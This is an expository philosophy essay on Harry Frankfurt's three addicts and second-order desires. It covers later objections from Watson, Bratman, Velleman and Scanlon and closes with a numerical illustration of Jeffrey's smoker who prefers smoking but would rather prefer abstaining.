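# Willing and unwilling addicts: second-order desires and what a person values

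## Frankfurt's three addicts and desires about desires

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has one, and so does a student who would like to want to study. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea prominent in modern philosophy with *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which describes three drug addicts who have the same craving and differ only in their attitude to it. Philosophers have since used the three addicts to argue about free will, blame, and which desire reflects what a person values when that person wants two incompatible things. This last question also comes up well outside addiction.

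Frankfurt thought that philosophers had started to use the word "person" for anything with both a mind and a body, which would include many animals. He proposed instead that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. Other animals have desires and make choices, and some even seem to deliberate, but as far as we know, only human beings also have desires about their desires. On this account, a member of another species could in principle be a person, and some human beings might not be.

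### Orders of desire

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as take a drug, go for a walk, or stay in bed. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so that someone can want to do a thing without feeling anything in particular about it, without knowing that he wants to, while wanting something else far more, or even while sincerely believing that he doesn't want to. A person's first-order desires are therefore numerous and often conflict, and many never lead to action.

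In Frankfurt's technical sense, a person's will is the first-order desire that moves him when he acts, or that would move him if he did. This is different from what he intends. Someone can firmly intend to stay sober tonight and drink anyway because the desire to drink was stronger, and in that case his will was the desire to drink. In ordinary English we would say almost the opposite, that his will failed him, and a reader who forgets Frankfurt's definition will misread most of what he says about addicts.

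Frankfurt uses the example of a physician to distinguish two kinds of second-order desire. The physician gives psychotherapy to narcotics addicts and believes he could help them better if he knew what it is like to crave the drug, so he wants to crave it. Copying the sensations would not be enough, because he wants a genuine desire that inclines him to some extent to take the drug. But he does not want to take it. He may have no desire for the drug at present, and he may arrange things so that he cannot get any once the craving begins. His wanting to want the drug therefore does not show that he wants to take it.

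Unlike the physician, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him to act. Having that desire is not enough for him if the desire to read the news is stronger. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. The man gets what he wants only if he works, but the physician gets what he wants as soon as he feels a desire for the drug, even if he never takes it.

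The physician can want to crave the drug without craving it at all, but Frankfurt thinks the man at his desk must already have some desire to concentrate, because he could not coherently want that desire to move him if he lacked it. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows for possible exceptions, such as someone who admires a friend so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves the friend, without knowing what that is.

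Wanting not to have a desire is different from wanting it not to move you to act, though the two are easily confused. Course notes from Pomona College describe the unwilling addict as a man who wants not to want drugs. That may well be true of him, but he is unwilling because of his preference about which desire moves him to act. Greenspan, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, illustrates the difference with her own years as a smoker. She did not object to the desire for cigarettes itself, only to smoking, because of its ill effects. If quitting while keeping the craving had been just as easy, that would have been adequate for her purposes. She wanted the craving not to move her, and she thinks Frankfurt would count her will as free if she had managed that while still having it.

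A second-order volition also need not be wise or moral. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form one capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. He writes that such volitions express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences." This is a thin notion of evaluation, which makes it hard to derive a person's values from their second-order volitions.

### One craving, three attitudes

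Frankfurt deliberately gives all three addicts the same physiological condition and an irresistible craving. If we regard them differently, the reason cannot be their bodies, the drug or the strength of the craving.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. He tries everything he can think of to resist and fails every time. Frankfurt holds that he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, although the desire is literally his.

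Frankfurt calls an agent a wanton if he has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. The wanton addict can be intelligent and can plan carefully how to get and take the drug, though the word "wanton" suggests recklessness. He may even have a desire to refrain that conflicts with his craving, in which case he will be partly dissatisfied whatever he does. But he does not care which desire prevails, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults, and says that adults in general may act wantonly more or less often. He concedes that it is somewhat arbitrary to deny the name "person" to a creature that has some second-order desires but no second-order volitions.

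Frankfurt introduces the willing addict some pages later, when he turns to moral responsibility. This man is delighted with his addiction, and if his craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to revive it.

| | First-order desires | Second-order volition | Is his will free? | Does he take the drug of his own free will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | To take the drug; to refrain | That the desire to refrain be his will | No: he does not have the will he wants | No: he takes it against his will |
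| Wanton addict | To take the drug; perhaps also to refrain | None | No: he lacks free will "by default" | Frankfurt gives no verdict; the man does not meet his stated condition |
| Willing addict | To take the drug; Frankfurt mentions no desire to refrain | That the craving be his will | No: the craving would move him whatever he wanted | Yes |

Some retellings of the willing addict differ from Frankfurt's original. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, he has conflicting first-order desires, like the unwilling addict, and settles the conflict in favour of the craving. Frankfurt's own text describes no such conflict. This matters because overruling a desire to abstain is quite different from never having had one.

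### Having a free will and acting of one's own free will

The last two columns of the table cover similar-looking notions that Frankfurt deliberately distinguishes, so the "no" next to a "yes" in the bottom row is not a mistake.

Frankfurt starts from the old idea that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, which he roughly accepts as an account of freedom of action. An animal can have this freedom if nothing stops it from running where it likes, but we do not think it has free will. A person can also lose freedom of action and keep free will. Someone who has unknowingly lost the power to carry out his desires can still form them and choose among them as freely as before. Freedom of the will must therefore concern the desires themselves, and Frankfurt defines it, by analogy with freedom of action, as the freedom to have the will one wants. A person whose will is free could make any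 one of his first-order desires his will, or make another his will instead.

None of the addicts is free to have whatever will he wants. The unwilling addict has a will he wants to be without. The wanton has no preference about his will, so the question of getting the will he prefers never arises. The willing addict isn't free either, although many readers suppose he must be because he has the will he wants. His will would be the same even if he wanted a different one. If he woke up one morning disgusted with his addiction and wanted his desire to stop to take over, he would become an unwilling addict and still take the drug.

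Acting of one's own free will is less demanding than having a free will. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely and of his own free will if he does what he wants to do because he wants to do it, and the desire that moves him is his will because it is the will he wants. This holds whether or not he had any alternative. The willing addict meets these conditions. Frankfurt is "inclined" to explain this by saying that the addict's desire is overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes, each of which would have been enough. His craving moves him to act both because he is physiologically addicted and because he wants it to.

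Frankfurt used such cases to attack a widely held principle, that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Greenspan recounts a neater example from one of Frankfurt's later essays. A man who is unknowingly addicted to a drug decides to take some just because he likes the effects. Had he decided against it, the addiction would have made him take it anyway. The addiction is a backup that plays no part in what actually happens, because the man's own decision is enough to make him take the drug. The willing addict's addiction, by contrast, is active the whole time.

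That makes the willing addict the harder case for Frankfurt, and the claim that his wanting the craving to win is a second cause of its winning is open to doubt. A supporter who cheers for a team that is certain to win does not help it win. Frankfurt can answer that the man would work to restore the craving if it weakened, so his attitude does help to sustain it. But while the addiction is at full strength his attitude has no effect, and an attitude that would have an effect in other circumstances is closer to the backup in Greenspan's example than to a cause. Still, if we only want to know the man's attitude towards his craving, it does not matter much whether that attitude has any effect.

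The table has a blank for the wanton because Frankfurt gives sufficient conditions for acting of one's own free will but does not say outright that they are necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry strengthens them to an "if and only if", which implies that the wanton does not act of his own free will. That is a natural reading, though Frankfurt himself does not draw this conclusion about the wanton.

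### Four questions asked of the same cases

People who discuss the addicts may be asking whether an addict's will is free, whether he is morally responsible for taking the drug, which of his desires is his own, or what he values. Answering one of these questions does not fully settle the others.

The willing addict's will is not free, but according to Frankfurt he may still be responsible. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that this holds even if somebody else deliberately made him an addict. Frankfurt is less explicit about the unwilling addict, but he says that responsibility requires having acted freely and that this man takes the drug against his will, so it follows that the man is not responsible. Frankfurt's position is usually understood this way, including by Sripada (2017), who defends the position in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*. Sripada values the two cases because they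 distinguish two theories of responsibility that usually give the same results. The addicts should not differ in responsibility if it depends on control, since neither has any, but only the willing addict is responsible if it depends on whether an action expresses the agent's self.

Greenspan disagrees with part of this. She smoked against her own higher-order wishes for years and considers herself responsible for it, because she had a capacity for reflective self-control that she could have used. Her example shows that disowning a desire is not in itself an excuse for acting on it. It does not refute the verdict on the unwilling addict, because his craving is by stipulation irresistible, while hers was strong but resistible. She also observes that if a smoker comes to identify with her habit, her level of responsibility seems to stay the same.

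Philosophers discuss which desires are a person's own under the name of identification. Frankfurt writes that the unwilling addict, by forming a second-order volition, makes the desire to abstain "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the craving. Critics soon asked why a second-order desire should have this power when a person can be estranged from his second-order desires too. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, raise a separate difficulty with the example of an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to get drunk not to move her. That desire may still be so central to who she is that she could not honestly disown it. They prefer to say that a desire is someone's own if it is robust, meaning it would survive new experience, information and reflection. They allow that Frankfurt's account may instead capture which desires a person *willingly* owns.

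If Sayre-McCord and Smith are right about the alcoholic, we still do not know what she values. She might recognise drinking as characteristic of her, as one might recognise a bad temper, and see nothing good in it. Sayre-McCord and Smith point out that theorists have wanted an account of ownership for different purposes. Frankfurt wanted it to explain freedom. Others, including Gary Watson and Michael Bratman, have hoped that it would also explain what it is to value something, but Frankfurt later argued that it could not. So the popular inference that the unwilling addict does not really value the drug, because he rejects his craving, goes beyond Frankfurt's 1971 paper.

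The questions here are which desires are a person's own and what the person values. Freedom and responsibility matter only where an argument about one of these questions depends on them.

### Making it true and being a sign that it is true

The unwilling addict rejects, or repudiates, his craving, while the willing addict approves of, or endorses, his. If we grant that the unwilling addict does not value the drug, his repudiation could be connected with this fact in two quite different ways.

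An addict's repudiation of his desire for a drug is constitutive if rejecting the desire makes it true that he does not value the drug, just as a letter of resignation ends a person's employment. It is evidential if it is a more or less reliable sign of whether he values the drug, just as a doctor's note gives an employer reason to believe that an employee is ill but does not make him ill. In that case, whether the addict values the drug depends on something else, perhaps on what he believes to be worthwhile or on what he would choose in various circumstances.

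If repudiating a desire is only evidence of what a person values, he can repudiate it sincerely and still be wrong about his values. He may have absorbed his family's contempt for drinkers, or he may be speaking on an unusually bad morning, so an observer should weigh what he says against everything else known about him. If repudiation is constitutive of what he values, he cannot be wrong in this way, and the bad morning matters only if it means that he has not really repudiated the desire. Most defenders of a constitutive view would add conditions, such as that the attitude be settled or that the person be well informed. The more conditions they add, the closer the two views come in practice. The views still differ about why the conditions matter, because on the constitutive view they determine which repudiations have authority, while on the evidential view they make repudiation more reliable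 evidence.

The two views still disagree in principle about the wanton, who neither endorses nor repudiates his craving. If only endorsement can make a thing valued, he does not value the drug, however much he enjoys it or however cleverly he pursues it. Greenspan's cat, which by her account sometimes comes when called because it feels like being petted, would also value nothing. On the evidential view, the lack of an endorsement only means we have one less source of information about what the wanton values, and he may still value the drug a good deal.

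Even a firm believer in the constitutive view needs evidence, however. The view gives authority to an addict's second-order volitions, but other people can only infer these from his words and behaviour. An addict who tells a judge, a doctor or his mother that he hates his craving has a motive to say so whether or not it is true.

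## The view that endorsement makes a desire one's own

On hierarchical theories, a person's higher-order attitudes determine which desires are his own. These theories make sense of the unwilling addict's complaint that his craving moves him against his will. He has sided with his desire to abstain, so he can admit that he has the craving and still describe it as a force opposing him.

The hierarchical theory handles these cases better than the obvious alternatives. If a person's own desire were his strongest, the unwilling addict's craving would be his own, since he always acts on it. If cravings were alien because of how they feel, the willing addict's would be alien too. If a person's own desires were the ones that are good for her, a contented mountaineer's love of dangerous climbs would not be her own. The theory relies only on the person's own attitudes, so we can apply it without deciding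 whether drugs or mountaineering are bad for people. Frankfurt also uses it to explain why a free will is worth wanting. Someone whose will conflicts with his second-order volitions is estranged from himself and feels like a bystander to what he does.

Frankfurt does not think that people must always be inspecting their desires, though the addict's desperate struggle may suggest it. Some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or effort, while others are nasty and put up no resistance.

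The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a parallel account of autonomy, meaning a person's government of himself. In *Acting Freely* (1970) he proposed that a person acts freely when he acts for reasons that he doesn't mind acting for. This condition is weaker than Frankfurt's, because the wanton addict, who doesn't mind his craving, meets it. By 1976 Dworkin required that the person identify with his motives and that he come to do so independently, without manipulation or deceit, so the history of the attitude matters too. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he instead described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. This avoids the awkward result that an unwilling addict could make himself autonomous just by dropping his objection to the craving.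 But the unwilling addict has a good deal of this capacity, since he reflects on his craving and tries hard to change it. Dworkin's later account therefore doesn't determine which of the addict's desires is his own, and for that we still need something like identification.

### Watson's regress objection

Gary Watson, another American philosopher, accepted Frankfurt's description of the addicts but denied that orders of desire explain it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether a person could be a wanton about his own second-order volitions. We can set out his argument in steps:

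1. The unwilling addict has a craving and a desire to abstain, and we want to know what makes the desire to abstain his own when the craving is not.
2. Frankfurt answers that the addict has a second-order volition in favour of abstaining.
3. But a second-order volition is itself a desire, and merely having a desire does not make it one's own in this sense, or the craving would qualify too.
4. So something must give the second-order volition its authority. If a third-order volition does so, we can ask the same question about that, and so on without end.
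5. If the series stops somewhere, the person has no attitude to the desire at the top, and he may care as little about it as the wanton addict cares about his craving.

The addict might want to act on his desire to abstain, but also want to act on his craving, because he admires his reckless friends. He would then have conflicting second-order desires as well as conflicting first-order ones, and he might not care how either conflict turns out. Watson writes that adding second-order volitions only increases "the number of contenders".

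Frankfurt had already allowed that second-order desires can conflict. If the conflict is bad enough, he says, the person has no second-order volition and becomes a helpless bystander like the unwilling addict, though in a different way. But this doesn't cover the person Watson's argument is about, who has a single, unopposed second-order desire and is indifferent to it.

A defender can say that second-order volitions differ from cravings in more than their object, which would block the third step, or that a desire can have authority even if no further desire endorses it, which would block the fifth. Frankfurt initially gave the second reply.

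### Decisive commitment and wholeheartedness

In 1971 Frankfurt thought that nothing but common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevents someone from forming desires of ever higher orders, a tendency he called "humanization run wild". But he held that a person can stop without being arbitrary. Suppose a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If we ask whether he wants to want this, he can properly say that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders. Frankfurt thought it relatively unimportant whether we say that the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or that it makes asking about them pointless.

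It does matter, though, whether the commitment generates the confirming desires or removes the point of asking about them. If it generates them, they get whatever authority they have from the commitment and cannot be the source of its authority. If it removes the point of asking, we still need to know what a commitment is and why it has this effect. Watson therefore argues that Frankfurt faces a dilemma. Either a decisive commitment is just an arbitrary refusal to consider higher-order desires, or the commitment, rather than the orders of desire, makes a desire one's own. In the second case, it is unclear why the commitment must be to a desire. An addict can commit himself to quitting, which is a course of action. Watson went on to base his own theory on judgements about which courses of action are worth taking.

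Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). *Freedom as Satisfaction* (Rostbøll 2004), a critical study of Frankfurt's successive accounts of freedom, reconstructs the reply. Frankfurt concedes that a desire does not have authority just because it is of a higher order, and that the person must really want to be moved by the higher-order volition. To show how this is possible without a regress, he compares the person to a man doing a sum. The man can check his answer as often as he likes, but at some point he adopts it without reservation, believing that further accurate checks would only confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary, because he has no conflict or doubt left to resolve. Frankfurt concludes that a commitment is decisive if the person makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind.

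An addict could think about what the drug has done to him, ask himself whether he really wants his desire to abstain to win, see that more thought would bring him back to the same answer, and stop. That seems a fair answer to the charge that stopping there is arbitrary, but it is less clear that it explains why his commitment has authority. Repeated checks of a sum agree because the sum has a correct answer and the person checking has found it. If the addict's reflections would keep agreeing because abstaining really is better, his commitment seems to get its authority from his being right, or from his judging that he is. If they would keep agreeing only because his attitudes are stable, the same could be true of a stubborn prejudice.

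The 1987 account also makes identification an act. Frankfurt says that by deciding in favour of a desire a person makes it fully his own and "constitutes himself". But a person can decide something without identifying with the decision. Rostbøll credits this objection to the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who pointed to decisions that people make unwittingly. An addict might realise, halfway to the dealer's flat, that he unwittingly decided to go there an hour ago, and be appalled. If we need to ask whether he identifies with his decision, the decision cannot explain identification.

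Frankfurt's distinction between two ways of settling a conflict of desires survives this objection, and it bears on what a person values. Sometimes we only rank our desires. Someone with one free evening may decide to work instead of seeing her friends, and still fully want to see them. In other cases we reject a desire altogether, so that it has no place in the ranking. Frankfurt calls such a desire an "outlaw". The addict who says "I love it, but I can't afford to lose my job" has ranked his desires. He has not repudiated the craving, and he may still see some good in the drug. An addict makes the craving an outlaw only if he denies that it has any claim on him.

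### Satisfaction and the worn-out addict

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) Frankfurt gave up the idea that identification is a kind of decision. Instead, the person must be satisfied with the endorsing higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes. A satisfied person may know that his condition could improve without any sacrifice, and not care. Satisfaction doesn't consist in believing that things are fine or choosing to leave them as they are, because we could then ask whether the person was satisfied with that belief or choice. Bratman, as cited in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), describes satisfaction as "a structural feature of the psychic system". Because it is such a feature and not a further desire, it doesn't start a new regress.

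Appealing to satisfaction stops the regress, but many people have no interest in changing themselves for reasons that don't reflect self-government. The philosopher David Velleman observes that satisfaction may come from depression, and Peeters, an undergraduate writing in a student journal, adds boredom, laziness and resignation. We need to distinguish several worn-out addicts to judge how serious this problem is.

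An addict who has tried to quit twenty times may stop trying but still wish that his desire to abstain would win. Frankfurt can still count him as an unwilling addict, because the higher-order desire he is satisfied with is his desire to be moved to abstain. Another addict is so tired that he no longer wishes anything about his craving. Frankfurt doesn't have to count him as a willing addict, because he has no endorsing desire to be satisfied with. He has become something like a wanton. A third addict, after the same twenty failures, starts to want the craving to win, and has no interest in changing that because he has no energy left for changing anything. This case is a problem for Frankfurt because the addict has an endorsing desire and is satisfied with it, yet we hesitate to say that he has made the craving his own.

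Frankfurt answers that the absence of any urge to change must be reflective, not "wantonly unselfconscious". It must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with him. The exhausted addict's contentment does not qualify, because it comes from exhaustion. Rostbøll objects that satisfaction must require no judgement, attitude or act to prevent the regress, yet must depend on an evaluation to distinguish the satisfied person from the wanton. Rostbøll cannot see how someone evaluates his own condition without taking a stance on it.

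I think this objection is right about the wording but can be softened. Frankfurt might say that the evaluation comes first and satisfaction follows, as a reader who has thought an argument through may have no further questions. Having no questions is not another thought about the argument, but it results from thinking. Frankfurt (2005) later said that people put considerable effort into finding out what they are really like and whether anything can be done about it, which is the sort of reflection he needs here. But then satisfaction no longer gives the attitude its authority by itself. The authority depends on the reflection that produced the satisfaction, and we still have to ask what makes that reflection authoritative.

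Critics also complain that satisfaction is passive. Peeters finds this inconsistent with Frankfurt's claim that autonomy means being active in our motives and choices. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a later reappraisal of Frankfurt, is more sympathetic. It argues that critics have often missed his aim, which is to show how we can avoid being passive in what we care about while still caring about some things because we cannot help it. We don't choose to love our children, yet few of us feel that this love merely happens to us. But we don't choose an irresistible craving either, so Frankfurt needs a way to distinguish the two.

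### Bratman's policies about what to treat as a reason

Bratman keeps Frankfurt's idea that a person can take sides among his desires, but replaces the second-order volition with a policy. In his theory of action, plans settle questions in advance so that we don't have to keep reopening them, and policies are plans for recurring situations. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) he describes what he calls self-governing policies, which settle whether, and with how much weight, to treat a desire as giving a reason in one's deliberation.

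Bratman thinks a policy of this kind has authority because of what it does over time. According to theories of personal identity in the tradition of John Locke, somebody today is the same person as somebody ten years ago because of psychological ties such as memories, lasting traits, and intentions he formed then and carried out later. Plans and policies create and maintain many of these ties. A policy can therefore represent where a person stands without being endorsed by a higher policy, because it helps make him a single agent whose life extends over time. Bratman also requires that the person have no other self-governing policy that conflicts with this one, which is his version of satisfaction. His account blocks Watson's third step because it distinguishes a policy from a craving by its function and not just by its object.

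Suppose the unwilling addict has a policy of giving his craving no weight as a reason for taking the drug, so that when he plans his week, he does not count the drug's pleasure in favour of anything. He can still take the craving into account as a fact about himself. He knows he will want to spend his wages on the drug on Friday, so he asks his sister to look after them. On Friday he borrows money and takes the drug. The policy did not control what he did that evening, but it shaped the rest of his week, and it explains why he regards Friday as a defeat and goes back to his sister on Monday. The willing addict's policy would be to give the craving weight, and he might choose his job and friends to suit it. The wanton has no such policy and acts on whichever desire is strongest at the time.

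A policy of not treating the craving as a reason suits the unwilling addict better than an ordinary resolution to abstain. On Bratman's theory, our plans should be consistent with what we believe we will do, so a man who knows that his craving is irresistible cannot sensibly plan to abstain. But he can consistently refuse to treat the craving as a reason, because that policy is about how he deliberates, and he may keep to it even while he takes the drug. His rejection of the craving is then more than a wish, and it affects his life in ways that other people can look for.

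Bratman's account also handles the exhausted addict more neatly than satisfaction alone did. If the man only feels a vague contentment with his craving, he has no policy and has endorsed nothing. But he might be so tired of fighting the craving that he adopts a policy of giving in to it. This policy would organise his life quite effectively, and if he had no competing policy, Bratman would have to say that it represents where he stands. Some readers will accept this, since people do sincerely make peace with things out of tiredness.

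Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, raises a different difficulty. He argues that an unwilling addict can be a planning addict, whose intentions are stable although his actions aren't fully attributable to him. Such an addict may plan days ahead how to get the drug, swap shifts, save money, and stick to the plan when something more attractive comes up. Bratman can reply that these are plans for getting the drug, not policies about what to treat as a reason. That seems correct, but it shows that organising a life over time isn't enough to give a plan authority. In a long addiction, plans for getting the drug may organise a man's week far more thoroughly than any rule he has against taking it. The rule differs partly because it concerns his reasons, and a sceptic will ask why plans about reasons should have an authority that other plans lack.

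### Velleman's missing agent

According to the standard philosophical explanation of action, a person's desires and beliefs cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman objected that in this explanation nobody does anything, and the person is only the place where these events happen. The unwilling addict illustrates the problem. His desire for the drug and his beliefs about how to get it cause him to take it, as the standard explanation requires, yet he feels that he had no part in it.

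Frankfurt saw the same problem and added a second-order volition so that the agent would take part. But a second-order volition is another mental event, and an agent can be as detached from it as from a craving. If we say that the agent identifies with the volition, we assume that he takes part without explaining what his contribution consists in. So Velleman's objection would remain even if we could stop the regress of desires, because we would still have to show that something in the series amounts to the agent's taking part.

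Velleman's own solution is to look for a motive that plays the agent's role. When a person weighs his reasons and adds his support to the stronger ones, he is moved by a desire to act in accordance with reasons. He cannot step back from this desire and assess it while remaining an agent, because assessing it would mean looking for reasons, which the desire itself would move him to do. The regress ends here because he can't disown this motive and doesn't need to endorse it. When the unwilling addict's craving overcomes him, it defeats this desire. The answer is ingenious, but the willing and the unwilling addict may both have this motive, so we can't use it to determine which of them values the drug. For that we would need to know what each of them takes to be a reason.

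Peeters recounts that Velleman also doubts whether identification is good for us. In *Identification and Identity*, Velleman discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The patient acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, so the two feelings kept pulling him in opposite directions. Velleman thinks the man's illness came from something very like Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence, which is to cut oneself off from one of the competing desires. He suggests that we are indulging in a "common defensive fantasy" when we think that some of our motives are us and others are not.

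Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, while identification doesn't require hiding anything. This is a good reply in the addict's case, because he is well aware of his craving and may talk about it constantly. Still, Velleman gives us a reason to be careful with people's descriptions of themselves. Someone ashamed of a desire can sincerely believe "that isn't me" because the belief is comforting.

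### Scanlon's doubts about desire

Most of these arguments assume that we know what a desire is, and T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, thinks that the trouble begins with this assumption. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) reads Frankfurt's 1971 account as treating first-order desires as just states that move us to act, and second-order volitions as states of the same sort with a different object. If so, my second-order volition to act out of loyalty conflicts with my desire for safety only as my desire to reach the harbour conflicts with the tide. The tide gets in my way, but it makes no claim that I could reject. I can overrule something only if it makes a claim, so a craving that is merely a force can be at most a nuisance, like tiredness, and not an outlaw.

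Scanlon thinks that a desire, in the ordinary sense, usually involves something's seeming to us to be a reason. Someone who wants a second piece of chocolate cake sees its taste as a reason to eat it, and the taste may still seem like a reason after he judges that it isn't a good enough one. This gives two ways to understand the unwilling addict. On the reading that Scanlon had assumed for years, the pleasure and relief the drug would bring keep seeming to the addict to be reasons, although he judges without reservation that they are not good ones. On the other reading, he feels a strong urge but sees no reason at all to act on it. Scanlon came to think that Frankfurt meant the second, because Frankfurt writes in later work that passions such as cravings have no authority of their own and move us by brute force. Scanlon doesn't deny that such an addict is possible, but he thinks the case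 is much more unusual than the first.

Frankfurt's later remarks also offer an answer to Watson. If cravings are brute forces and higher-order attitudes are something else, then a second-order volition is not just one more desire, and the third step of the regress fails. But, as Scanlon observes, the word "desire" now covers two different kinds of thing, and this difference in kind, rather than the difference in order, explains the authority of second-order volitions. A defender of Frankfurt may accept this, since Frankfurt's original concern was the distinction between a person's stance and the forces acting on him. The defender must then explain what a stance is without defining it as a desire about a desire.

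Scanlon also denies that repudiating an attitude always disowns it. He imagines a husband who never spontaneously thinks of his wife's feelings when he makes plans, but knows this about himself and always goes back to check. His considered judgement is admirable, but his wife might still wish he didn't need to check, and she would not be wrong to think the lapse was his. By the same reasoning, if the drug keeps striking an addict as worth taking, that is a fact about him even if he rejects the thought every time. How we should count it depends on whether we are judging him, living with him, or trying to find out what he values.

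### When a repudiation would have authority

Given these objections, a defender can no longer say that every second-order volition settles whether a desire is a person's own, but can easily add several conditions. The addict must object to being moved by the craving, not merely rank the drug below his job. He must have no conflicting attitude of equal standing, since someone who, after equal thought, disowns his craving every Monday and welcomes it every Friday has not settled the matter. His objection must also affect how he thinks and plans, as when he asks his sister to keep his wages.

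It is harder to say why a person's lack of objection to a desire must have come about for the right reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) classes hierarchical and plan-based theories as "coherentist" because they require harmony between an action and some state representing the agent's point of view. On a strict version, it makes no difference where the higher-order attitude came from or whether it is rational or well-informed, so an addict with no objection to his irresistible urge governs himself. Few people who have thought about the exhausted addict will be happy with that.

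Rostbøll borrows conditions from the philosopher Richard Double to meet this difficulty. The person must know his own mind, be willing to question his desires critically, reason competently, and have some power over his mental states. Rostbøll imagines an addict who knows that the drug will kill him early, wants to live more than he wants the drug, and concludes that he endorses his addiction. If the addict can't see that his conclusion doesn't follow, we have little reason to defer to it. The condition about power should require only that an addict's attitude to his craving respond to his thinking. If it required power over the craving itself, no unwilling addict could meet it, and we would have to disregard his repudiation just because the craving is strong.

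These conditions probably threaten endorsements more often than repudiations. Rostbøll mainly worries that a willing addict may have adapted his second-order volition to a craving he cannot change, and then believe that he takes the drug only because he wants to. An addict who repudiates his craving has not adapted to it in this way. He may have adapted to something else, such as the demands of his family or a court, but his craving gives him a strong incentive to accept the craving, not to repudiate it.

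A defender who adds such conditions still has to explain why they matter. If he says that exhaustion disqualifies an endorsement because exhausted people are bad judges of what is worthwhile, he is treating endorsement as a sign of what is worthwhile, or of what the person would think if rested. He has then replaced the constitutive view with the evidential one. To keep the constitutive view, the defender must say that the exhausted addict has not really taken a side. That is plausible if the addict has merely stopped struggling, but much less plausible if, though tired, he says that the drug is all he wants now and arranges his life accordingly.

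## The view that valuing is wanting to want

Frankfurt's theory is about which desires are a person's own, but other philosophers have used it to explain what a person values. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe the proposal, an agent values the objects of the desires she has ratified at a higher order. The unwilling addict would then value abstaining, not the drug, because he wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. The willing addict would value the drug.

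An addict endorses a desire, but he values a drug or a way of life. To connect the two, the proposal has to assume that a person approves of wanting something because he approves of the thing itself, and the theory of ownership doesn't supply that premise. The assumption is usually true. Someone who is glad that she loves her garden normally thinks well of gardens. But people can be glad or sorry that they want something for other reasons, and most of the problems with the proposal come from those cases.

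Watson held that a person has free will to the extent that he can bring his desires into line with what he values. According to *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, this account and Frankfurt's would converge if what we value is simply what we want to want, as the American philosopher David Lewis believed.

### Jeffrey's smoker

Before Lewis, the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out how to write such attitudes down precisely. His article *Preference among Preferences* (1974, reprinted with revisions in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, 1983) relies on his theory that preferences rank propositions, or ways things might be. "I smoke tonight" and "I abstain tonight" are two such propositions. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is another, so a person can rank that too.

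Jeffrey's smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would rather have the opposite preference. If S stands for "he smokes" and A for "he abstains", his attitude is:

**(S pref A) and ((A pref S) pref (S pref A))**

In words, he prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would rather have the opposite preference. This is consistent. He would contradict himself if he preferred each option to the other at the same time, but the formula doesn't imply that he prefers abstaining. "A pref S" appears only as one of the two conditions he is comparing, and it is the one he isn't in. He can have one preference and wish he had the other, just as someone can live in Leeds and wish they lived in Lisbon.

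A formula can be consistent and still describe someone who could not exist, so it helps to construct a smoker who fits it. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it might come true, weighted by how likely each is if it does come true. Suppose that a smoker is unsure what he will do or want next month. He gives 2 points to smoking and 3 points to being someone who would rather abstain, and he cares about nothing else. The numbers are invented.

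| What happens next month | Value to him now | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He smokes and prefers smoking | 2 | 60% |
| He abstains and prefers smoking | 0 | 10% |
| He smokes and prefers abstaining | 5 | 20% |
| He abstains and prefers abstaining | 3 | 10% |

The desirability of smoking is (0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5) ÷ 0.8 = 2.75, and that of abstaining is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 3) ÷ 0.2 = 1.5, so he prefers to smoke. The desirability of preferring to abstain is (0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 3) ÷ 0.3, or about 4.3, and the desirability of preferring to smoke is (0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7, so he would rather prefer abstaining. These are the attitudes in Jeffrey's formula. The outcome he likes best is to smoke while preferring not to, which is a strange ideal, though perhaps a familiar one.

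This works only because he thinks he might not act on his preferences. If he were certain to do whatever he preferred, the two middle rows would have zero probability. Smoking would always go with preferring to smoke, with a value of 2, and abstaining with preferring to abstain, with a value of 3, so he would have to rank the preferences in the same order as the acts. He must also care about his preferences for some reason besides the acts they lead to. If he cared only about whether he smoked, and wanted to smoke, he would not want a preference that made him less likely to do it.

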